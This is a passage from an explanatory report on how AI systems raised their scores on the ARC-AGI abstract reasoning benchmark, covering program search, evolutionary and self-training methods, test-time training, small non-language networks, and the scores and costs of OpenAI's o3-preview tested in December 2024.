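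Both studies found that the examples were a reliable check on the programs. Wang and colleagues saw only one task where a program passed every example but failed the test. Tan and Motani found programs that fitted the examples for 53 tasks, and the programs failed the test on three of them. The failure rate could be higher on harder tasks, where there are more ways for a program to be nearly right.

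### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a score of 50% on 100 tasks drawn at random from the public evaluation set, after about six days of work. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task. His system then selected the 12 whose outputs were closest to the example outputs, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 corrected versions of them.

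Greenblatt put much of his work into the prompt. GPT-4o accepts images, but he found that it could not reliably read the colours in a grid larger than 12 by 12. He therefore added text that labelled each cell like a square on a chessboard, grouped touching cells of one colour into shapes, and listed the cells that changed between input and output. He also included solved tasks with detailed reasoning that he had written by hand. He used different prompts for tasks that change the grid's size and tasks that don't.

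He measured how the score on the 100 tasks changed as he added these features:

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Separate prompts by grid size, with cell labels and shapes | 1,024 | 27% |
| List of changed cells added | 1,024 | 30% |
| The same | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts combined, with corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

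The corrections solved about a fifth of the 63% of tasks that were still unsolved, adding 13 points to the score. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without them would have taken about 100,000 programs per task with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the basic one. Showing GPT-4o what its program had produced was therefore far more efficient than asking for more programs.

Greenblatt also estimated that a score of 70% would take about two million programs per task. He assumed that corrections would always fix a fifth of the remaining failures, so the search would have to reach 62.5% without them. That is 28.5 points above the 34% he got with 2,048 programs, or nine to ten more doublings at three points per doubling. The same reasoning gives about 110 million programs for 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about 100 million per task, at a cost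 of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, and Greenblatt called the assumption about corrections dubious.

The 50% is for three guesses per test grid, and it falls to 48% with two. He had tuned his prompts partly on public evaluation tasks, but not on the 100 used for this score. On 100 training tasks he had not used in development, the same method scored 72%. He originally claimed a record in the post by comparing his 50% with an earlier system's 34% on the private set. After readers pointed out that the earlier system had scored about as well as his on the public tasks, he agreed that he would not have made the claim had he known.

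ARC Prize made a better comparison by also testing his system on unpublished tasks. With two guesses, it scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set, whose tasks are unpublished. The program that won the 2020 contest scored nearly as well on the public set, at 39%, but only 17% on the semi-private one. GPT-4o with direct prompting scored 9% and 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the 43% came from 2,048 programs per task, a quarter of the number used for the original 50%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain his system's score, since it did not drop on the unpublished tasks.

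### Evolution and self-training

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, extended the correction step in late 2024. In his system, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote a batch of programs. The system ranked them by how many example grids they got completely right, and then by how many cells they got right in the other grids. Claude then revised the best programs to produce the next generation. The system ran for up to four generations and needed no more than 500 programs for any task.

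Ranking alone can discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve the first two examples and a single program solves the third, the top ten will all fail the third. Berman therefore ran a second track in which Claude saw several parents at once, including, for each example, at least one program that had solved it, if any had.

Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set and 58.5% on the public evaluation set, according to Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize reports 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself on the semi-private set. Some of the difference may come from the model, because Berman used its latest version and ARC Prize had published the 14% months earlier. His evidence that using several generations helps is also weak. With 200 programs per task, four generations of 50 solved 45 of 60 training tasks and one generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

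ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists costs of $2,900 for Berman's system and $40,000 for its predecessor, Greenblatt's, but the larger figure is Greenblatt's estimate for all his experiments, not for one run. OpenAI's o3-preview beat Berman's score within two weeks. In September 2025 Berman introduced a system that evolves instructions in English instead of Python, which he described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. It scored 29.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

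In all these systems, the model stayed the same however many programs it wrote. Pourcel and colleagues built a system called SOAR, which instead trained open models on the results of their own searches. For each of the 400 training tasks, a model wrote 3,000 programs and then made 3,000 revisions. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on a selection of these and used the improved model for another search. They repeated this cycle four times.

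Most of the programs were wrong, but SOAR could learn from them too. Suppose a program for the invented task grows lines upwards instead of downwards. It fails that task but correctly solves another in which lines grow upwards. SOAR runs each selected program on the example inputs and replaces the original outputs with the program's own, so each failed program provides a new task with a known solution. This technique is called hindsight relabelling.

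After the four cycles, the models went through two more cycles on the public evaluation tasks, using the examples but not the answers. All scores below are for that set, and the searches were allowed two guesses. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs, no training | 6,000 programs, after SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7 | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
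| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14 | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 (123) | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Five models combined | – | – | 52.0% |

The 52% score required five models and 30,000 programs per task, and the best single model reached 45.5%. The combined system produced a correct grid for 57.25% of the tasks, but the voting step failed to select some of those grids. These scores are on public tasks, so they are less reliable than Greenblatt's and Berman's scores on the semi-private set.

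SOAR also showed that sampling more programs has limits. Without SOAR's training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 programs per task. Even with 12,600 programs, enough to match the computation used in SOAR's first cycle, it scored far below the trained version.

### Who solved the tasks?

Many readers thought Greenblatt deserved the credit for his result. He, rather than GPT-4o, had studied the benchmark, noticed what the model was bad at and planned to get around it by generating and testing thousands of programs. His design also relied partly on knowledge specific to ARC. For example, the search rejected any answer identical to the test input, because Greenblatt knew that no ARC task has such an answer. That rule would have eliminated the faulty program for the invented task.

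Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that "certainly some credit goes to me and some to GPT4o". He wrote that the system would have done much worse without his careful design, but would not have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. He described most of his contribution as teaching the model and helping it see the grids. He argued that a programmer's ability also depends partly on other people, since a child abandoned in the woods would grow up to be a poor programmer, and that he would do badly on ARC himself if he could not see. In another reply, he added that giving a model worked examples and many attempts doesn't mean he did its thinking.

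His measurements support part of this reply. The labels, shapes and lists of changes raised the score only from 25% to 30% at 1,024 programs per task. The basic prompt had already scored far above GPT-4o's 9% with direct prompting on the public set, although that prompt also contained hand-written reasoning and the search was allowed three guesses. Most of the gain therefore came from writing, testing and correcting programs, which is ordinary software development and not specific to ARC.

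The search could find a solution only if the model wrote it. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies about as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers, far less than it takes to specify a working ten-line program. Feedback during corrections supplies more, but the model still has to work out what to change. The choice of model also mattered in the other studies. Tan and Motani found GPT-3.5 and the open models of 2023 too weak for their method. In the SOAR study, the same search, before any training, solved nearly twice as many tasks with the largest model as with the smallest.

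A related objection is that thousands of attempts amount to brute force. Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, asked how much brute force a method can use before it violates the spirit of the test. ARC Prize noted that people consider only a handful of solutions to a task. Greenblatt answered on the Redwood Research blog that random Python programs would not work nearly as well, and that an updated version of his method solved 36% of the public evaluation tasks with only about 256 programs each. That is still far more than a person needs, so it counts against the system under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which rewards efficiency.

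A score of 43% is hard to interpret because searches without a language model have scored in the same range. Chollet and colleagues report that one such program reached 40% on the private set, and that the combined entries to the 2020 contest reached 49%. Those programs used grid operations that people had designed for ARC, whereas GPT-4o wrote in a general-purpose language. Even so, a score in the forties doesn't by itself show that a system forms abstractions as people do.

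Chollet had anticipated the dispute in 2019 with the idea of "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. By this standard, Tan and Motani's 45% is weak evidence, because they had built their functions around some of the training tasks. Greenblatt's and Berman's semi-private scores are stronger evidence, since neither man had seen those tasks, though both knew what ARC tasks are like. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize Foundation has gone further for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor of 2026, by excluding custom harnesses from its official leaderboard.

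The result also depends on having examples that can expose a wrong answer at once, which ARC provides and most problems don't. For this reason, Berman doubted that his own approach would lead to general AI. He wrote that checking a guess on ARC takes only a run of the program, but checking whether an argument is sound may take a system as capable as the one that produced it.

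## How did training a model on each puzzle raise the scores?

The systems that wrote programs, apart from SOAR, left the language model's weights unchanged. Test-time training changes them by briefly training the model on a task's examples before it answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported that this method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public evaluation set. The two highest-scoring teams in the 2024 contest also used it. A year later, small neural networks with no training on language reached similar scores using related methods, which cast doubt on what such scores measure.

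### Practice problems from three examples

Suppose that a task has three example pairs, A, B and C, and a test grid. The model can't practise on the test grid, because its answer is secret, but the task supplies the answers for A, B and C. Holding out each pair in turn gives three practice problems:

```
              Examples shown     Grid to solve     Known answer
Problem 1     B and C            input of A        output of A
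Problem 2     A and C            input of B        output of B
Problem 3     A and B            input of C        output of C
```

Each problem has the same form as the real task, so the model practises working out a rule from some pairs and applying it to another grid. Training on one pair at a time would give it no practice at comparing examples.

Three problems are very few, and a model could memorise their answers without learning the rule. The software therefore makes altered copies by rotating and reflecting the grids and exchanging colours, with the same change to every grid in a problem. Here is the first example of the invented task, in which coloured cells grow lines downwards, before and after a quarter turn clockwise and a change from red (2) to green (3):

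```
             Input      Output

Original     0 2 0      0 2 0
             0 0 0      0 2 0
             0 0 0      0 2 0

Altered      0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 3      3 3 3
             0 0 0      0 0 0
```

In the altered problem, lines grow to the left. This is a new puzzle with a related rule, and the software produces its answer by transforming the known output in the same way. A grid has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), and the two remaining examples can appear in either order. Three pairs thus yield 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 problems without changing any colours. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per task to save time.

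The model then trains on these problems. For each one, the training procedure calculates a loss:

```
loss = −log P(correct output | the other pairs, the held-out input)
```

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct grid, so the loss is small when P is high. The procedure changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for one problem after another.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many systems train a small add-on instead, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each chosen table W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a narrow side of 64 contain about half a million together. After the task, the system discards the add-on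 and starts the next task from the original model.

In the last step, the model solves the real test grid in many transformed views. If the software has rotated the task clockwise, it rotates the model's answer back. Identical answers then count as votes for the same grid. Voting helps here, as it does with programs, because correct answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ. Some views may also be easier for the model to read. In 2023, GPT-4 did far better with horizontal objects than with vertical ones, and a quarter turn makes vertical objects horizontal.

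### MindsAI and the hidden tasks

In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) describe how their team, MindsAI, developed the method in ARC's offline contests. An early version won the 2023 contest, and the team ended that year with 33% on the private set, according to Chollet and colleagues.

Their model was a version of LongT5, a language model from Google. They first trained it on large numbers of generated puzzles, along with computer code and other text. They then measured what voting and fine-tuning added on the 100 private tasks, with two guesses per test grid and two hours on one graphics processor (GPU):

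| Model | Direct answer | Transformed views and voting | Fine-tuning on each task as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, full training | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about a tenth of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Small, about a tenth of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |

For the base model, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and fine-tuning then tripled it. The 2.6 figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight additional solved tasks. The runs with voting also used beam search, which keeps several partly written grids and drops the least probable ones, so beam search may explain part of that gain. Fine-tuning added another 26 tasks, far more than chance would explain.

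The large model scored higher than the base model before fine-tuning, but well below it afterward. Cole and Osman think this is because the base model had been trained on far more puzzles. If a model has already learned that grids come in pairs and that simple rules are more likely than complicated ones, the brief fine-tuning on each puzzle can focus on what is new in it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in size as well as in training.

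They also offer two explanations of why fine-tuning helps so much. One is that the model may look for the wrong feature when it reads the grids. In one of their examples, the correct answer is the colour of the line that crosses no others, but a solver might look for the thinnest line and discard the information it needs. Training on a held-out pair that the thinnest-line rule gets wrong changes how the model reads the grids. The other explanation is that the model has the right rule but gets a cell or two wrong, and practice makes it more precise. Either error is enough to fail the whole task, so we can't tell from the scores alone how common each one is.

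### Which steps matter

The MindsAI team adjusted all of its model's weights, while Akyürek and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on for each task. Their main model was Llama 3, an open model from Meta, which they had already fine-tuned on artificial ARC-style puzzles. The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% includes the effect of voting as well as training.

To find out which steps mattered, they removed or replaced them one at a time. For these tests they used a smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on 80 of the public evaluation tasks. The full method solved about six times as many tasks as the same model without test-time training. Each change below made it worse:

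| Change to the method | Tasks lost | Share of the full method's successes |
|---|---|---|
| No rotations, reflections or colour changes in training | 16 | 55% |
| Training on single pairs, without other examples in view | 11 | 38% |
| One add-on shared by all tasks | 7 | 24% |

The altered copies therefore mattered most, and they rely on the developers' knowledge that an ARC puzzle still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours. Sharing one add-on among tasks probably did harm because all ARC tasks have a similar form, so what the model learns from one can interfere with another. The researchers had also used these 80 tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may have inflated the full method's score.

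Test-time training also reduced the advantage of larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model started out ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model, but after training they solved the same number of tasks. The method also works outside ARC, though with a smaller gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 27 kinds of problem, most of them verbal, training on ten examples of each kind, without rotations or colour changes, raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%.

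The highest score came from combining the method with another group's models. Akyürek and colleagues reached 53.0% by applying their training to a model that Li, Hu and others had built to write grids directly, and 61.9% by adding the same group's program-writing model (one table in the paper gives 62.8%). That is close to the 60.2% that people recruited online averaged with two attempts. But the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize treats two scores as consistent if they are within ten points of each other, and this gap is larger. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks may differ more from the training data, and they acknowledge that Llama's original training data may have included the public tasks. The evidence that the system matched the average person therefore applies only to the public tasks.

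### When to write a program and when to write the grid

The combination worked because the two models solved different tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They use "induction" to mean program synthesis, here in Python, and "transduction" to mean predicting the test output directly, without stating a rule.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained both models on the same problems. They wrote programs by hand for 100 of the training tasks, along with a second program for each task that produced new input grids. Language models then recombined and varied these programs to make many thousands of new puzzles with known solutions. The researchers used these puzzles to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one to write programs and the other to write grids.

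The copy that wrote programs and the copy that predicted answers directly solved mostly different tasks. To rule out luck, the researchers trained many pairs of models from different random starting points, and each method tended to solve the same tasks each time. On ConceptARC, a set of easier tasks grouped by concept, programs did best at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. Code is exact and can chain several operations, but judgements about how a shape looks are awkward to define in code.

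The models' difficulties also differed from people's. The models scored higher than people on the 20% of tasks that people found hardest, and lower on the 20% that people found easiest. Li and colleagues suggest that some rules are simple to write as code but hard for people to spot, while people's prior knowledge makes other tasks effortless.

With more training puzzles, the group obtained these scores on the public evaluation set with two guesses:

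| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 per task | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
| The same, with answers ranked across transformed views | 43.0% |
| Programs first, direct prediction as a fallback | 56.8% |

In the last row, the system submits a program's output if any program fits the examples. Otherwise it uses direct prediction, which always gives an answer but can't be checked against the examples this way. In an earlier experiment by the group, about 9% of the programs that fitted every example still gave the wrong output for the test grid.

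Further training let the direct model solve many tasks that at first only the program-writing model could solve. Akyürek and colleagues report that the direct model originally solved 42.2% of the tasks the program-writing model could solve, and 73.5% after their more thorough test-time training. Much of the apparent weakness of direct prediction therefore came from too little training on each task.

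### The final standings of ARC Prize 2024

The offline contest ran from June to November 2024 and drew 1,430 teams. Each entry had to attempt the 100 private tasks in under 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, on a single P100, a GPU that dates from 2016. Entries had no internet access, so they couldn't send the tasks to a commercial model such as GPT-4o. A prize of $600,000 awaited the first team to reach 85% and publish its solution, but nobody came close. Chollet and colleagues give the following results:

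| Team | Score | Main method | Published its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Test-time training | No |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Test-time training | Yes |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Test-time training and program synthesis | Yes |
| alijs | 40% | Program search without a language model | Yes |

MindsAI had the highest score but kept its code private, so the first prize went to the ARChitects. MindsAI's lead of two tasks in 100 is too small to show that its system was better. Cole and Osman's later paper gives MindsAI's 2024 score as 58%, but the contest's figure is 55.5%. The ARChitects started from an open 8-billion-parameter model and added their own method of choosing between candidate answers, which favoured those that remained stable when the task was rotated or recoloured.

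Li and colleagues' full system needed too much computing to enter. A reduced version without test-time training scored 19% on the private set and 36.5% on the public one. Direct prediction alone scored 18% on the private set, which contradicts Chollet and colleagues' statement that no direct-prediction system without test-time training had passed 11%. The gap between systems with and without test-time training was therefore somewhat narrower than that statement implied, though still large.

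Each contest entry could use only about $10 of computing. On the separate leaderboard for systems that used commercial models, developers could spend up to $10,000, yet the best score there at the time was Berman's 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects'. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but the thousandfold larger budget gave no clear advantage. A modest model that trained on each puzzle did about as well as a far more capable one that wrote hundreds of programs.

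### Small networks without language training

All the systems with test-time training described so far started from a language model. In 2025 three projects dispensed with it. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as images with a system called VARC. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, which learns from nothing but the puzzle it is trying to solve. All of these results are for the public evaluation set with two guesses:

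| System | Parameters | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The task in hand | 20% |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC and ConceptARC tasks | 44.6% |
| VARC | 18 million | ARC tasks and generated examples | 54.5% |
| VARC, several networks voting | 73 million | The same | 60.4% |

For comparison, the Llama model that reached 47.1% has over a thousand times as many parameters as TRM.

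TRM repeatedly corrects a draft answer. It holds the puzzle, the current answer and a set of numbers used as scratch paper. The network updates the scratch numbers six times and then revises the answer. Each improvement step runs this cycle three times, and there are up to 16 steps. Training compares the draft with the correct grid after every step, so the network learns to improve a faulty answer and doesn't have to produce a perfect one at once. TRM also chooses its answers by voting across its results on 1,000 altered copies of each task. A larger network that had to answer in a single pass scored 21.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* records that TRM won that year's first prize for a paper.

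VARC gives the network each grid's two-dimensional layout, which is obscured when the grid is written as a line of text. It places each grid on a larger canvas at a random position and size, cuts the canvas into small squares, and uses a standard image-processing network to predict the colour of every cell in the output. A version without these visual features scored 27.7 points lower, at about 27%. Randomly resizing the grids accounted for 6.2 of those points, and two-dimensional position labels accounted for another important part. Voting over 510 views instead of using a single view also raised the score with one guess from 35.9% to 49.8%.

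A network with about 18 million parameters doubled its score when its design encoded which cells were neighbours. This fits evidence from 2023 that GPT-4 struggled partly because it read grids as text.

CompressARC is the most extreme case, because its network starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. For the invented task, listing every output cell takes more information than giving the inputs and one rule that fills cells downwards. Applying the same rule then gives the missing answer.

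In practice, the network turns a short code, made of random-looking numbers, into a complete set of grids for the task, including the unknown output. Training adjusts both the code and the weights to reduce this total:

```
description length ≈ information in the code
                   + information needed to correct the known grids
```

The unknown grid adds nothing to the total, so the network fills it in based on its description of the other grids. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. One puzzle requires colouring boxes according to their direction from the centre. After a successful run on this puzzle, the code contained little except the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching directions with colours, which is very close to the rule a person would state.

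CompressARC's performance depends heavily on its designers' choices, however. Liao and Gu built the network so that exchanging colours, reordering examples or rotating a grid would change its output in the corresponding way. They also gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and they used the training puzzles to guide these choices. A standard image network trained under the same restrictions solved three of the 400 tasks (0.75%).

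### How much training the small networks need

The published scores of TRM and VARC are hard to compare because the two systems were trained on different data for different lengths of time. TRM's original training data also included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, mixed together. It did not include the answers to the test grids, but a solver that receives one new task at a time cannot train on the evaluation examples in advance.

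Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, removed these differences. They trained both networks only on the examples in ARC's training tasks and then had them adapt to each evaluation task separately. They tried five amounts of earlier training, including none, and four test-time settings. The best results were:

| Conditions | VARC | TRM |
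|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 54.5% | 44.6% |
| ARC training tasks, then test-time training | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Test-time training only | 35.5% | 19.6% |

Several conditions changed at once, so the drops in score in the second row have no single cause. VARC trained without the roughly 400,000 generated examples it had originally used, and TRM trained without the ConceptARC tasks or early access to the evaluation examples.

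More test-time training helped in all 20 comparisons. For a task with three example pairs, the researchers raised the number of times the network trained on an example from about 15,000 to about 300,000. The median gain was 6.1 percentage points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, but the time per task rose from at most two or three minutes to between 22 and 30 minutes on a modern GPU. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

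The bottom row is consistent with CompressARC's result. A network that starts with random weights and sees only altered copies of two to four example pairs can solve between a fifth and a third of the public evaluation tasks. Hu and colleagues had found 26.4% for VARC under this condition, with less training per task.

### Do these scores require general reasoning?

TRM can't read a sentence or write a program, and it has no use outside the kinds of puzzle it trained on. Yet it scored 45%, and a program search without any neural network reached 40% in the 2024 contest, so scores at this level don't require general reasoning. A score of 45% is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that a language model has general reasoning.

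TRM's result also weakens the argument made from low scores in 2023. TRM is a narrow network with less general intelligence than GPT-4, yet it solved four times as many tasks, so a lack of general intelligence can't by itself explain GPT-4's failures. TRM had a design suited to grids, a chance to correct its draft answers and about three days of training on four powerful GPUs. GPT-4 had to answer from a single reading of an unfamiliar format, with its weights fixed.

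The small networks arguably do something close to what Chollet wanted to measure, since they learn a new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize (2025) describes their training as a search for a program that solves the task, carried out in the network's weights instead of in code. CompressARC has the best claim under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by the prior knowledge and experience behind it. It has almost no experience, but it does have prior knowledge, because Liao and Gu built much of what they knew about ARC into the network's design. The near-total failure of the standard image network shows how much that knowledge contributed. VARC and TRM rely less on a specialised design but far more on experience, so none of the three keeps both prior knowledge and experience low.

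The argument is weaker for higher scores. The best of these small systems reached about 60% on the public tasks, and only by combining several networks. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, so it must have solved many tasks of a kind that the small systems still could not solve.

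## What was tested in December 2024, and where does the figure of 91% come from?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it had not yet released. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, and presented the scores during the announcement. The highest score was 91.5%, on the public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download. On the 100 unpublished tasks of the semi-private set, o3-preview scored at most 87.5%.

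A claim that AI had reached 91% on ARC by the end of 2024 refers to the public tasks. No model scored above 90% on the semi-private tasks until a year later.

### Four scores on two sets of tasks

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two levels of test-time compute, which is computation spent while answering, as opposed to during training. The model wrote 6 answers, or samples, for each task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that the foundation last revised in December 2025:

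| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Listed cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $27 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

With the extra samples, the model solved about half of the semi-private tasks it had failed with six. On the public set, the number of tasks it solved rose from about 331 to 366.

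With so few tasks, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. If a system would solve a share p of all tasks of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of:

```
√( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

A score of 87.5% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 81% to 94%. A score of 91.5% on 400 tasks has a standard error of 1.4 points and a range of 89% to 94%. The standard error formula treats the tasks as a random sample and leaves out variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

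The four-point gap between the public and semi-private scores is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. It is also within the ten points that ARC Prize's policy allows. So the gap isn't evidence that o3-preview had memorised public tasks, though it doesn't rule that out.

The range for the semi-private score also includes 85%, the threshold for the contest's grand prize. The model passed 85% on these 100 tasks, but it might have fallen short on another 100 of the same difficulty. It could not have entered the contest anyway, because it was an online model.

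### How far ahead of earlier models was it?

The gap from earlier results on the semi-private set is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o had scored 5% with direct prompting. In September 2024, ARC Prize gave the same prompt to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it scored 18%. It took an average of 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 minutes for GPT-4o.

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* lists 32% for the full o1 at its highest setting and about 50% for o1 Pro, a version that uses more computation. If the o1 Pro figure is roughly right, the rise to 75.7% was less abrupt than a comparison with the full o1 suggests.

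Berman's program search, the best earlier system on the semi-private set, had scored 53.6%. Even with six samples, o3-preview beat it by 22 points. No single entry in the 2024 offline contest had passed 55.5% on the private set, but ARC Prize reported that a large combination of entries could score 81%. Existing programs could therefore already solve most of the private tasks between them, but no single system before o3-preview had solved such a large share of ARC tasks.

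### How the samples became an answer

OpenAI has not published how o3-preview turned its samples into a final answer. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell wrote that she understood the samples to be independent replies to the same prompt, with the most frequent grid chosen as the answer. Six months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gave a similar account. OpenAI had told the testers to set a number of samples as well as the usual setting for how long the model reasons, which the article gives as an example of running many chains of thought in parallel and combining them by a vote or some other form of consensus.

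The token counts fit this description, at least for the semi-private tasks:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 335,000 | 55,800 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 57 million | 55,700 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 278,000 | 46,300 |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 23.8 million | 23,200 |

On the semi-private set, the average sample was almost the same length at both levels of computation, as expected if the extra computation only produced more samples of the same kind. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the average sample was as long as a short novel. The number of tokens rose 170-fold, but the average time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many samples must have run at the same time.

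Oddly, the samples in the last row are only half as long as those in the row above. The lengths would match if the model had written 512 samples for each public task instead of 1,024. ARC Prize has not explained the difference, so the model may have reached 91.5% with half the listed number of samples.

Voting among more samples helps when the model writes the correct grid more often than any other, but not reliably. Suppose the model writes the correct grid in 30% of its samples and a different wrong grid in each of the rest. Among six samples, the correct grid appears at least twice 58% of the time and then wins the vote. If it appears only once, all six grids are tied, and two guesses chosen at random include it a third of the time. The overall chance of success is 68%. With 1,024 samples, the correct grid gets about 300 votes and every other grid gets one, so success is practically certain.

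More samples make the vote less accurate if the model often makes the same mistakes. If two wrong grids each appear in 25% of samples and the correct one in 10%, six samples will sometimes put the correct grid among the top two by luck, but 1,024 almost never will. Unlike a program search, a vote among grids can't use the examples to eliminate the popular wrong answers.

Mitchell at first called the use of over 1,000 samples "brute force", then withdrew the term because the model generates its chains of thought intelligently. She still thought that so much computation conflicted with an assumption that had attracted her to ARC, namely that a solver should need few resources for a new task.

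### The tasks it could not solve

ARC Prize published the model's attempts at the public tasks. It described the 34 tasks the model failed as straightforward for humans and asked for help explaining the failures. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out one whose solution he thought was obvious. The solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn any rectangle a line crosses blue.

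Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had tested GPT-4 on ARC with Banerjee, looked for a pattern in the failures. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, written under the name anokas, he sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Earlier models did well on the smallest tasks but struggled with those above about 512 cells, while o3-preview's limit was perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model that can handle somewhat larger grids than its predecessor may solve far more tasks.

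In the human results of LeGris and colleagues, people's success hardly depended on grid size, which suggests that larger tasks do not have harder rules. The model did better than the average participant on small tasks and worse on the largest. In several failures it had evidently applied the right rule but left out a row or wrote a grid of the wrong size.

Bober-Irizar also tested OpenAI's smaller model o1-mini on enlarged tasks. He duplicated every row and column, which makes each grid four times as big but leaves the rule much the same. o1-mini had solved 57 of the original tasks when ARC Prize tested it. When Bober-Irizar repeated those 57, it solved 39 on the first try, and it solved only eight of those 39 in their enlarged versions. Some of this drop is due to chance, because o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. But it lost 18 of 57 tasks on a simple repeat, which is a much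 smaller drop than losing 31 of 39.

Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated how well earlier models reason and overstated how much o3 improved. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 on horizontal and vertical objects. His evidence is weaker for o3-preview than for o1-mini, because he had no access to o3-preview and could only analyse its published answers. Its failures on large grids could have causes other than grid size.

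### What did the test cost?

The published costs for the same run have ranged from about $3,000 to over $30,000 per task. OpenAI never sold o3-preview and has not disclosed what the test cost. ARC Prize instead multiplied the number of tokens by the price of some other model, and it changed the price twice. The following costs are for the semi-private tasks, calculated from the token counts:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
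|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

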